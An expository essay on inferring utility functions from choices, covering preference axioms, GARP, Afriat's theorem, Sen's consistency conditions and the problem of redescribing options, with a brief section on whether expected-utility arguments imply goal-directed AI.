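# Inferring utility functions from behaviour: how regular choices must be, and how much data it takes

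## Choices, preferences and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might face, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. Economists use such functions to describe shoppers, savers and gamblers. We cannot observe a utility function directly, so we have to infer it from behaviour. We record what the agent chose and what it passed up, then look for numbers under which each choice was the best one available. Economists call this revealed preference theory.

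Inferring a utility function from choices can fail because no utility function describes them, or because many describe them equally well.

### What an observer records

The simplest choice data come from offering an agent two options, such as tea and coffee, and recording which one it takes. Comparing every pair gets laborious, since ten options already make 45.

A menu is the set of options available on one occasion, and it can contain more than two. A diner who orders soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie has chosen it over both alternatives, but her choice doesn't show how she ranks salad against pie.

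When an agent chooses within a budget, the observer records the prices and the bundle of goods the agent bought. Suppose bread costs $2 a loaf and milk $1 a litre, and a shopper with $10 to spend buys three loaves and four litres. The prices and the budget determine the menu, which is every bundle that costs $10 or less. Four loaves and one litre cost $9, so the shopper could have bought that bundle but didn't. A single purchase therefore shows that the shopper chose one bundle over many others.

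With all these records, it can be hard to tell preference from indifference. Someone who orders soup rather than salad may prefer soup or may not care either way. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, asks how anyone could tell the difference after seeing only a few choices from the same pair.

### The preference relation

A preference relation ranks options in pairs. The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y for the agent. If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, the agent strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. Economists and philosophers disagree over whether the relation is a mental state or shorthand for choices, but the formal conditions on it are the same either way.

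**Completeness** requires that for any two options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. This excludes options that the agent cannot compare. Being unable to compare two careers is different from being indifferent between them. A small bonus for one career would settle the choice for someone who is indifferent, but someone who cannot compare the careers may still be unable to choose after the bonus. Hausman finds nothing irrational in being unable to compare options. He suggests treating completeness as a limit on where the theory applies, because people who cannot compare two things cannot choose between them for reasons.

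**Transitivity** requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. The best-known defence is the money pump. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and who starts with z, should be willing to pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z. She would then have z again, minus three fees. Transitivity seems less plausible for indifference. In a long series of cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, a drinker who cannot taste a single grain may be indifferent between each cup and the next, but still much prefer the first cup to the last.

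**Continuity** requires that if every option in a sequence is at least as good as y, and the sequence converges to x, then x is at least as good as y. The same must hold for "at most as good". This is automatic when the set of options is finite. In Hausman's example of a violation, Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties. She prefers a slow car to a fast one that is less efficient, however small the difference, but when the difference reaches zero she prefers the fast one.

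In the 1950s, the economist Gerard Debreu proved that if an agent's preferences over bundles of goods are complete, transitive and continuous, and the set of possible bundles is connected (roughly, in one piece), then some continuous utility function u represents them, meaning that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Completeness and transitivity are also necessary, because any two numbers can be compared and the order of numbers is transitive.

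For a finite set, scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as reproduces the ranking. Continuity matters on infinite sets. No utility function of any kind represents Helen's preferences when efficiency and acceleration vary continuously. At each level of efficiency, the function would need a gap between its value for a slow car and its value for a fast one, and the gaps for different levels could not overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level would need a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels and only countably many fractions.

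### How much the numbers mean

Suppose Ana prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. In the first set, the step from tea to coffee is as large as the step from water to tea, while in the second it is 98 times as large. We can't distinguish the two sets by her choices among the three drinks, because both put the drinks in the same order. Utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning that it is unique only up to an increasing transformation and only the order of the numbers carries information. A drink's utility records its place in Ana's ranking but doesn't explain it, so Hausman warns against saying that she takes coffee *because* it has more utility, as though utility were a kind of pleasure that drinks contain in different amounts.

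Gambles can help distinguish between the two sets of numbers. Suppose Ana can choose either tea for certain or a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads and water on tails. The first set gives the toss an average value of 2, the same as tea. The second gives it an average of 50.5, compared with 2 for tea. If Ana values gambles by these averages, an observer can learn something from her choice that her ranking of the drinks could not show.

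According to expected utility theory, agents value a gamble by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 which preferences the theory describes. The options are now lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. Preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, as before. Continuity now means that if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The new axiom, independence, is that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. Hausman separately lists a reduction postulate, by which the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery with the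 same overall probabilities.

These axioms let an observer construct the utilities. The observer assigns 1 to coffee, Ana's best outcome, and 0 to water, her worst. By continuity, there is some probability of coffee at which Ana is indifferent between tea and a gamble on coffee or water. If that probability is 0.7, tea has utility 0.7. The axioms also give the utility of a coin toss between tea and water. By independence, Ana is indifferent between this toss and one that replaces tea with its equivalent gamble. By reduction, the second toss gives coffee with probability 0.35 and water with probability 0.65. The original toss therefore has utility 0.35, the average of 0.7 and 0. Any other lottery over the drinks can be reduced in the same way, and Ana prefers whichever one reduces to the greatest chance of coffee.

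The observer's only arbitrary choices were to assign 1 to coffee and 0 to water. If the observer had assigned 50 to coffee and 30 to water, tea would have been 44, and the difference between water and tea would still be 70% of the difference between water and coffee. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is therefore unique up to the choice of origin and unit, which means that u can be replaced only by au + b, where a is positive. Statisticians call this an interval scale, and the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales are examples. Squaring the original values gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which preserves the order of the drinks but misrepresents Ana's preferences between gambles.

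The axioms support reading these differences in utility only as a summary of which gambles Ana would accept. Hausman reads them as indicating how intense a preference is, but a high value for tea may come from dislike of risk as much as from fondness for tea. One also cannot compare Ana's 0.7 with another person's 0.7, because each scale has its own arbitrary origin and unit.

The additions are also easier to doubt than the conditions for ordinal utility. Someone who enjoys suspense may prefer a two-stage gamble to a one-stage gamble with the same odds, and that preference is hard to call irrational. Continuity has an uncomfortable consequence. A person who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture, must be willing to accept some small enough risk of the torture to get $100 instead of $10. Independence has a good argument in its favour. If two coin tosses pay the same on tails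 and one pays better on heads, choosing that one can never leave the agent worse off. Many theorists still reject the axiom because some choices that violate it look reasonable.

### Fit, uniqueness and prediction

Debreu, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, start from a complete preference relation, but an observer has only some choices to work from. The observer has to ask whether any utility function fits those choices, whether only one does, and whether that one will predict new choices. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

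A preference relation or utility function *rationalizes* a set of choices if it ranks every chosen option at least as high as everything else available on that occasion. Suppose Ana takes coffee over tea, tea over water, and water over coffee. No strict ranking rationalizes all three choices, but total indifference does, because an indifferent agent may take anything. Total indifference would rationalize any other data too, so asking whether choices can be rationalized is informative only if we exclude it, for instance by assuming that a shopper always wants more of some good.

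A preference or utility function is *identified* if it is the only one in the class under consideration that fits all the data that could be collected, and *partially identified* if the data only narrow the class. By convention, functions that differ only by a permitted change of scale count as one. Without ties, three drinks can be ranked in six ways. Seeing Ana choose coffee over tea leaves three of these rankings, and seeing her choose tea over water leaves one. The observer does not need to offer her coffee against water, because transitivity implies that she prefers coffee. These choices identify her ranking but not the utility of 0.7 for tea, which no number of choices among sure drinks could determine. To find it, the observer has to offer gambles and assume expected utility. Identification therefore depends on both the class of preferences considered and the data that could be collected.

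An observer can sometimes predict choices without identifying the full ranking. If the only observation is that Ana took coffee from a menu of all three drinks, two rankings remain possible. They disagree about tea and water, but both predict coffee from every menu that includes it. In other cases, even the full ranking is not enough for prediction. A ranking of the three drinks doesn't show where Ana would place lemonade, and if her tastes change overnight, it will fail on the old menus as well.

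Forecasting choices requires assumptions beyond completeness and transitivity. Hausman lists several that economists mostly leave unstated: preferences are stable, they do not depend on how the options are framed or which other options are present, and they determine choice, in that the agent takes a top-ranked option from those she believes to be available. He thinks most of these assumptions are false as they stand, and that independence of context is barely tenable even as an idealization.

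Preferences are *regular*, in the general sense, when they are stable, complete, transitive and unaffected by irrelevant context, so that a utility function can describe them. The *regularity condition* is a technical property of choice frequencies. It holds when adding an option to a menu never raises the probability that the agent chooses an option already there. Despite the similar names, an agent can meet this condition without having regular preferences. For example, an agent might follow one ranking on weekdays and the reverse ranking at weekends. If every menu comes up equally often on each day, her choice frequencies over the week satisfy the regularity condition, even though she has no stable ranking.

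### Samuelson and Houthakker

The programme of starting from choices dates from 1938, when Paul Samuelson published *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Over generations, consumer theory had dropped several assumptions, including that utility is measurable in units and that the utility of one good is independent of the others. It still relied on the analysis of indifference, which studies the exchanges of one good for another that would leave a consumer no better and no worse off. Samuelson thought this analysis retained "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He argued that if introspection cannot show how utility behaves, it cannot show the rates at which people would trade goods either. He also objected that economists were reasoning in a circle, because they assumed these rates followed a convenient pattern that led to plausible demand, then used the pattern to explain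 demand.

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference is stated only in terms of purchases. If a consumer buys bundle x when she could have afforded y, she does not on another occasion buy y when she could have afforded x. This rules out direct reversals but allows longer cycles, so a consumer might reveal a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x. *Transitivity of preferences* credits Rose with formally stating in 1958 that such cycles cannot occur with only two goods, but they can with three or more. Houthakker (1950), in *Revealed Preference and the Utility Function*, introduced the strong axiom, which forbids cycles of any length. He also showed that no stricter test of utility maximization is possible, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) recount in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*.

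An approach that began by avoiding utility had thus arrived at the exact conditions for it. Historians disagree about how to interpret this. Wong, in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes that the programme was completed and that Samuelson's successive papers are consistent with one another. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, thinks it is a common mistake to see the young Samuelson as determined to rid economics of utility, because he was already arguing for ordinal utility from about mid-1938.

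The more important limitation for anyone with actual data is that Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out, that the observer knows the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every combination of prices and income. Real records contain a finite number of purchases, and no test for such records existed until Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967.

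## When a utility function can explain a set of choices

Like total indifference, a utility function that gives 1 to every bundle the consumer ever bought and 0 to all the others fits any choices (Reny, 2014, *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*). Since explanations like these fit whatever she buys, the observer has to assume something about her preferences before her choices can count as evidence.

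For shopping, it is natural to assume that more is better, meaning that the consumer strictly prefers to have more of one good if they have no less of any other. A weaker assumption, called local non-satiation, is often enough. It requires only that every bundle has others arbitrarily close to it that the consumer strictly prefers.

Local non-satiation implies that a shopper strictly prefers the bundle she chose to any bundle that would have cost less. Suppose she spends $12 on bundle x when y would have cost $9. Every bundle close enough to y also costs less than $12, and she strictly prefers one of these, z, to y. She could have bought z but bought x, so x is at least as good as z and therefore strictly better than y. The argument fails if y also costs $12, because every bundle she prefers to y might then cost more than $12. The observer can then conclude only that x is at least as good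 as y.

One could instead rule out indifference. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, finds this harsh, because someone who doesn't care whether a screwdriver has a red or a blue handle would count as irrational for buying a red one today and a blue one tomorrow. He also warns against treating "she chose it, so she prefers it" as true by definition. A customer in a large wine shop has not looked at every bottle, so she may prefer one she didn't buy.

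### Cycles of revealed preference

The notation x R y means that the consumer bought x when y would have cost no more, and x P y means that she bought x when y would have cost strictly less. If more is better, any utility function U that rationalizes her purchases must have U(x) ≥ U(y) whenever x R y, and U(x) > U(y) whenever x P y.

Suppose a shopper buys two loaves of bread and five litres of milk, written (2, 5), when bread costs $1 a loaf and milk costs $2 a litre. When bread costs $2 and milk costs $1, she buys (5, 2).

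| Prices (bread, milk) | Cost of (2, 5) | Cost of (5, 2) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | $12 | $9 | (2, 5) |
| (2, 1) | $9 | $12 | (5, 2) |

The first purchase requires U(2, 5) > U(5, 2) and the second requires the opposite, so no utility function on which more is better can explain both. Her tastes may have changed between the two trips, or she may have made a mistake, and the observer cannot tell from the purchases which happened. The conflict would also disappear if the observer counted bread on the first trip and bread on the second as different goods.

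In the version of Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) that Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, use, there can be no pair with x R y and y P x. With three goods, a shopper can pass WARP and still contradict herself:

| Prices | Cost of (2, 1, 2) | Cost of (2, 2, 1) | Cost of (1, 2, 2) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | $10 | $9 | $11 | (2, 1, 2) |
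| (3, 1, 2) | $11 | $10 | $9 | (2, 2, 1) |
| (2, 3, 1) | $9 | $11 | $10 | (1, 2, 2) |

Each time, she passes up one cheaper bundle and cannot afford the other, so no two of her purchases conflict. But a utility function that explained all three purchases would need U(2, 1, 2) > U(2, 2, 1) > U(1, 2, 2) > U(2, 1, 2), which is impossible.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out every cycle of this kind. It requires that no chain of purchases x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ ends with xₖ P x₁. GARP allows cycles containing only R, because the consumer may be indifferent between all the bundles in them. The strong axiom (SARP) also forbids these cycles when the bundles differ. If each good costs $1 and a shopper buys (6, 4) one week and (4, 6) the next, she satisfies GARP but violates SARP. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, SARP is the right test if we want a utility function with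 exactly one best bundle in every budget.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and economists grade the size of a failure with measures such as the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI).

Whether a GARP violation shows that a shopper isn't maximizing utility also depends on whether she can buy goods in any quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two goods that come only in whole units. With $3 to spend, a shopper buys one unit of the first good when it costs $3 and the second costs $2. When the prices are swapped, she buys one unit of the second. She violates GARP, but a utility function that counts units explains both purchases, because she could never afford two. Each time, she could have bought one unit of the other good for a dollar less, so her choice would be strange if she had another use for the dollar. If she also always wants more of some divisible good, maximizing utility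 again implies GARP, even if the observer has no record of that good.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximizes a utility function on which more is better satisfies GARP, since a violation would require some bundle to have more utility than itself. The surprising part is the converse, which goes back to Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a paper published in a journal in 1967. For any finite set of purchases at positive prices, these four statements are equivalent:

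1. Some locally non-satiated preference relation rationalizes the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. For each purchase t there is a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

In the third statement, xₜ is the bundle bought on occasion t, pₜ is the list of prices, uₜ is the utility of xₜ, and λₜ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to the consumer on that occasion. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more xₛ would have cost than xₜ at those prices, and is negative if xₛ was cheaper. The inequality therefore sets an upper limit on the utility of xₛ. If xₛ would have cost $6 more than xₜ, its utility can be at most uₜ + 6λₜ, and if it would have cost $3 less, at most uₜ − 3λₜ.

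The shopper who bought (2, 5) and then (5, 2) could each time have bought the other bundle for $3 less, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which cannot hold when both λs are positive.

Because the inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, linear programming can find a solution or show that none exists. Dziewulski and colleagues also prove the theorem by working down from the bundles at the top of the revealed ranking. They give each lower bundle a utility low enough to respect the limits that the higher ones impose, and then a λ high enough that the higher bundles' utilities respect the limits that the lower bundle imposes. Such a λ exists because the higher bundles would have cost more at the lower bundle's prices; otherwise the lower bundle would not rank below them. The proof needs GARP only for bundles on the same level, which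 all get the same utility. GARP ensures that, at the prices at which the consumer bought one of these bundles, none of the others would have cost less.

Once the observer has a solution, the utility function is

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Each purchase sets an upper limit on the utility of x, and U(x) is the lowest of these limits. If the consumer could have afforded a bundle y on occasion t, then y cost no more than xₜ, so the limit from that occasion is at most uₜ, and U(y) ≤ uₜ. The inequalities ensure that no other purchase sets a lower limit on the utility of xₜ, so U(xₜ) is exactly uₜ. Therefore xₜ is at least as good as everything else in its budget.

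The theorem let economists study demand without first guessing a formula for the utility function. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982), who coined the name GARP, showed how to use the theorem to test purchase data, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand.

### Two utility functions for the same purchases

Now suppose that a shopper buys (8, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs $12. The second bundle would have cost $9 on the first occasion, but the first would have cost $18 on the second, so she satisfies GARP. The Afriat inequalities reduce to

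3λ₁ ≤ u₁ − u₂ ≤ 6λ₂.

If u₁ = 0, λ₁ = 1 and u₂ = −3, then λ₂ can be any number from 0.5 upwards. The utility of a loaves and b litres is min(a + 2b − 12, a + 0.5b − 9) if λ₂ = 0.5, and min(a + 2b − 12, 2a + b − 15) if λ₂ = 1.

| Bundle | Utility if λ₂ = 0.5 | Utility if λ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 2) | −3 | −3 |
| (7, 2) | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 15) | −1.5 | 0 |

Both functions rationalize the purchases, but they rank (7, 2) and (0, 15) differently. Given a choice between the two, the shopper would take (7, 2) according to the first function and (0, 15) according to the second. She could not afford fifteen litres of milk on either occasion, so her purchases set no upper limit on its utility. If she could have afforded it on the second occasion, her choice would have shown that it was no better than the (5, 2) she bought, and therefore worse than (7, 2). At the second set of prices,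 the fifteen litres cost $3 more than she spent, and the two functions assign different utilities to that extra $3.

With finite data, passing GARP shows that some utility function fits the choices, but it normally doesn't identify which one, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also points out.

The purchases do settle some comparisons, which an appendix to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) identifies. One purchased bundle ranks at least as high as another under every locally non-satiated utility function that fits the data exactly when a chain of R leads from the first to the second. It ranks strictly higher under every such function exactly when such a chain contains a P.

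Without such a chain, a shopper's choices don't determine which of two bundles she prefers, even if she bought both. Suppose she buys (10, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 10) at prices (2, 1). She spends $12 each time, when the other bundle would have cost $21. Her choices fit a utility function that ranks the first bundle higher, one that ranks the second higher, and one that ranks them equally.

### Why budget data cannot test concavity

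The first statement of Afriat's theorem implies the fourth, although the fourth looks much stronger. If a locally non-satiated preference fits a finite set of purchases, so does a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function, even if the original preference is discontinuous or the consumer dislikes some goods. A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is always at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. For example, if two bundles have utilities of 10 and 20, the bundle halfway between them must have a utility of at least 15.

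Suppose Tom likes beer and wine but hates to drink both in one evening. His utility from a glasses of beer and b glasses of wine is a² + b², which is not concave. He spends all his money on whichever drink is cheaper, and takes either one if the prices are equal. Someone with utility a + b, who doesn't mind mixing, could make the same purchases. Since a + b is concave, no record of Tom's spending can show that his utility is not. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1950 that the regions of a consumer's preferences where concavity fails are "shrouded in eternal darkness". Polisson and Renou (2016) start from this remark in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*.

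Polisson and Renou's proof shows where the concave function comes from. Suppose a shopper buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), and prefers the bundles in that order. The numbers 100, 1 and 0 represent this ranking, but no concave utility function that rationalizes her purchases can take those values. It would have to give at least 50 to (3, 1), which is halfway between the best and worst bundles. At prices (2, 2), that bundle costs $8, the same as the (2, 2) she bought, so she should have bought it instead. Polisson and Renou use 3/4, 1/2 and 0. Now (3, 1) needs a utility of only 3/8, which is less than the 1/2 for (2, 2), so her purchase is consistent with these values. Only the order of the numbers matters, so an observer with finitely many bundles can always shrink the gaps between the higher values until a concave function fits.

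An observer who assumes expected utility can choose only the origin and unit of the utility numbers. Polisson and Renou note that concavity then restricts choices between gambles, where it amounts to risk aversion.

Reny shows that with infinite data, GARP is still necessary and sufficient for some utility function to fit, and that the function can be strictly increasing and quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. The function cannot always be concave, however. For concavity, *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) cites work by Kannai and by Apartsin and Kannai that finds necessary conditions stronger than GARP. This matters little in practice, because nobody has an infinite record of purchases. But Reny's result also implies that if no utility function explains a consumer's demand, some finite number of her choices would be enough to show it.

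Tom's choices can reveal his dislike of mixing if his options are not those of an ordinary budget. Suppose he chooses ten glasses of beer over six each of beer and wine, and on another evening chooses ten glasses of wine over the same mixture. If he liked mixtures, or at least didn't mind them, five of each would be at least as good as the worse of his two choices. Six of each would be better still, but he turned it down both times. His ranking is consistent, but it cannot be convex. Economists call preferences convex when a mixture is never worse than the worse of its parts.

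Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, turn this reasoning into a general test. For a finite set of options, they list everything that must be at least as good as the worst option in the set, given convexity and the observed choices. The set must contain an option that could be the worst, meaning that the choices don't reveal it to be strictly better than anything on the list. They also give an algorithm that keeps the number of checks manageable. Convexity can restrict choices more than GARP does, for instance when shops charge nonlinear prices. It adds no restriction if the bundles outside each budget form a convex set, as they do with ordinary linear prices.

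Smoothness is easier to test than concavity. If a shopper buys the same bundle, containing some of every good, at two different price ratios, any utility function that fits these choices must have a kink at that bundle, so it cannot be differentiable. Dziewulski and colleagues report that an infinitely differentiable utility function exists if the choices satisfy SARP and the shopper buys different bundles at different prices.

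### Choices from menus without prices

With dishes or job offers, there may be no prices to separate strict preference from indifference. The usual solution is to assume that the observer knows every option the agent would accept from a menu. If a diner would accept soup or pie but never salad, then she likes soup and pie equally and prefers both to salad. Dean doubts that anyone ever has such data, because we see only the one dish the diner orders.

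If the observer does know what the agent accepts from every possible menu of a finite set of options, two conditions are necessary and sufficient for a complete and transitive preference to explain it. They come from the economist Amartya Sen:

- **Property alpha:** an option that the agent accepts from a large menu is also acceptable from any smaller menu that contains it. If the diner accepts soup from soup, salad and pie, she accepts it from soup and salad.
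- **Property beta:** if the agent accepts two options from a small menu, and accepts one of them from a larger menu that includes the small one, she accepts the other from the larger menu too. If soup and pie are both acceptable when they are the only dishes, then adding salad cannot leave soup acceptable and pie not.

Ten options make 1,023 menus. Dean points out that the 165 menus of two or three options are enough, but pairs alone are not enough. Suppose that an agent accepts only coffee from coffee and tea, only tea from tea and water, and only water from water and coffee. No ranking explains her choices, yet she satisfies both properties because none of these menus contains another. A menu of all three drinks would reveal a violation. If she accepted coffee from it, for example, alpha would require her to accept coffee from water and coffee, which she does not.

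Marcel Richter's theorem of 1966 covers records with missing menus. Write x R y if the agent accepts x from some menu that contains y, and x P y if she also rejects y from that menu. Richter's congruence axiom is that no chain of R ends with a P back to its starting point. This has the same form as GARP, with a rejection in place of a lower price. The axiom holds exactly when there is a preference relation whose best options on every observed menu are precisely those the agent accepts. The theorem needs no assumptions about what the options are, so it does not guarantee that the preference is continuous.

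### Other ways for one option to be better

Afriat ruled out total indifference by assuming that more is better, which makes sense only for bundles of goods. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, replace this assumption with any ordering that the observer is willing to assume everyone respects. For gambles over money, the ordering might be first-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one gamble above another if, for every amount, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that amount or more, and for at least one amount it gives a higher chance.

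Suppose Ana chooses a 50% chance of $30 over $10 for certain. She then chooses $9 for certain over a 50% chance of $31. The two menus have no option in common, so her choices alone produce no cycle. The dominance ordering connects them:

- A 50% chance of $30 is at least as good as $10, because she chose it.
- $10 is better than $9, by dominance.
- $9 is at least as good as a 50% chance of $31, because she chose it.
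- A 50% chance of $31 is better than a 50% chance of $30, by dominance.

The chain returns to where it began, so no preference that respects dominance can explain both choices. Nishimura and colleagues prove that a preference that respects the ordering fits the data if and only if there are no cycles of this kind, meaning that no chain of observed choices and dominance comparisons leads from one option to another that strictly dominates it. The observer can therefore test whether any such preference explains someone's choices between gambles, without assuming that she follows expected utility.

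If the agent faced finitely many menus, and the options and the ordering meet some technical conditions, the observer can also find a continuous utility function, though it need not be concave. Nishimura and colleagues construct a preference under which an unchosen option ties for best only when the data and the ordering require it. Suppose a shopper buys two different bundles at the same prices. A convex preference would make every bundle on the line between them equally good, but the preference Nishimura and colleagues construct can rank the bundles in between lower.

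## What counts as the same option

To catch an agent in a contradiction, an observer has to recognize an option when it comes up again. The shopper who contradicted herself over bread and milk would be consistent if the bread on her two trips counted as different goods. Critics of utility theory have turned this into a general objection:

1. An agent is inconsistent only if the same option comes up more than once.
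2. Any two occasions differ in something, if only the date or the other options available.
3. The agent may care about that difference.
4. An observer can therefore always count the option as two different options, and the inconsistency disappears.

The first premise isn't quite true. Ana contradicted herself over gambles for $30 and $31 even though her two menus had no option in common. But the observer had to assume that she cared only about the money and her chances of getting it, so the third premise applies to her as well.

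### The last apple

A dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two. She accepts an apple from the larger menu but not from the smaller, which violates property alpha. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. The guest's choices make sense once we know that she thinks it rude to take the last apple.

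Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, recount another of Sen's examples. A distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If he had offered her tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home, because she would have learned something about him from the longer menu. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that she wants to avoid a certain kind of company, and that this can be described without mentioning the menu. The observer can treat "tea" as a gamble on what the host is like, with odds that change when he mentions cocaine. The apple is harder to handle this way, because being the last one is a fact about the menu.

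Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, discusses Maurice, whose preferences seem to form a circle. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and he considers that choice cultured. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. The circle disappears if staying at home counts as two options. From best to worst, Maurice ranks staying at home after turning down Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

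The same trick works for people with much worse reasons. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) describes an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. He nevertheless prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different options, Herb's preferences are transitive too.

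An observer could go further and include the whole menu in the description of each option, so that the guest chooses "an apple from a basket of two". Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that it is then logically impossible to violate the usual consistency conditions. No option appears on two menus, so the guest's choice from one basket can't conflict with her choice from another. For the same reason, the observer can no longer use her choice from one basket to predict her choice from the next.

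Transitivity still applies to Maurice's *preferences* over the new options. He must, for instance, rank the two ways of staying at home. But no menu could offer him both, because one requires Rome to be the only alternative and the other requires mountaineering to be the only alternative. His choices therefore can't show whether his preferences are transitive.

The philosopher Donald Davidson would not have seen this as a defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he compared preference to length. We would not know what it meant to measure length with numbers if "longer than" were not transitive, so we interpret our measurements to make it transitive. He thought we should do the same with "preferred to". On this view, redescribing Maurice's options is how we find out what he prefers. But transitivity then becomes a rule for interpreting people, so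 we learn nothing about Maurice from the fact that his preferences, once interpreted, obey it.

### A robot that only twitches

The objection gets stronger if utility depends on an agent's whole history, meaning everything it does and observes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of a robot that does nothing but twitch. If every history in which the robot always twitches has a utility of 1, and all others have a utility of 0, the robot maximizes utility perfectly.

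The construction works for any agent that follows a fixed rule, however erratic the rule looks. It assigns a utility of 1 to a history if every action in it follows the rule, and 0 otherwise. Following the rule therefore guarantees the agent a utility of 1, whatever the world is like and whatever probabilities the agent assigns. Excluding total indifference doesn't rule out this construction, because the utility function ranks some histories above others.

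Shah was responding to the argument that, because money pumps can exploit agents that violate the axioms of expected utility, a sufficiently capable AI will maximize expected utility and therefore pursue goals. The last step doesn't follow, because an agent like the twitching robot can maximize expected utility over histories without trying to bring about anything we would recognize as a goal.

Defining utility only over the state of the world at a given moment would avoid the problem, but it would exclude reasonable preferences about how that state came about. Someone may care whether she won a medal fairly or kept a promise, even if the final state is the same either way. A utility function over histories can represent these concerns, but it can also represent a preference for twitching.

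### Differences that justify a preference

Broome accepts that Maurice may count staying at home as two options but wants to limit when people can do this. As Filipović explains, under one version of the limit, two outcomes are different exactly when something about them could justify preferring one to the other. Under the other, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but the agent must be indifferent between any two that lack such a difference. Transitivity then rules out some preferences under either version. Maurice is consistent if cowardice makes staying at home worse, but Herb is inconsistent if being offered Volkswagen shares doesn't make Fiat shares worse.

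This adds a theory of value to a theory that was supposed to do without one. Many decision theorists follow Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself, and that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent with one another. Broome argues that they cannot keep this position, because unless they rule out some preferences directly, they must allow any pattern of choices.

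It is also unclear which differences justify splitting an option in two. Filipović imagines Maurice staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains, and feeling silly because he has just refused to climb one. Whether this feeling justifies a split depends on whether it makes staying at home worse. But to decide that, we seem to need to know already whether Maurice can reasonably treat staying at home after refusing a climb as different from staying at home otherwise. And if feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred should not.

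Broome's limit helps us decide when to criticize a set of preferences, but it can also mislead someone trying to predict choices. Herb hates buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, whether or not he should. An observer who counts Fiat as a single option because Herb has no good reason to distinguish the two cases will get his next choice wrong.

The philosopher James Dreier proposed asking Maurice instead. Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that Dreier thinks Maurice is rational if he really cares about how an option relates to the one he turned down, and irrational if he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle. A hypothetical question can test this, such as whether he would prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering.

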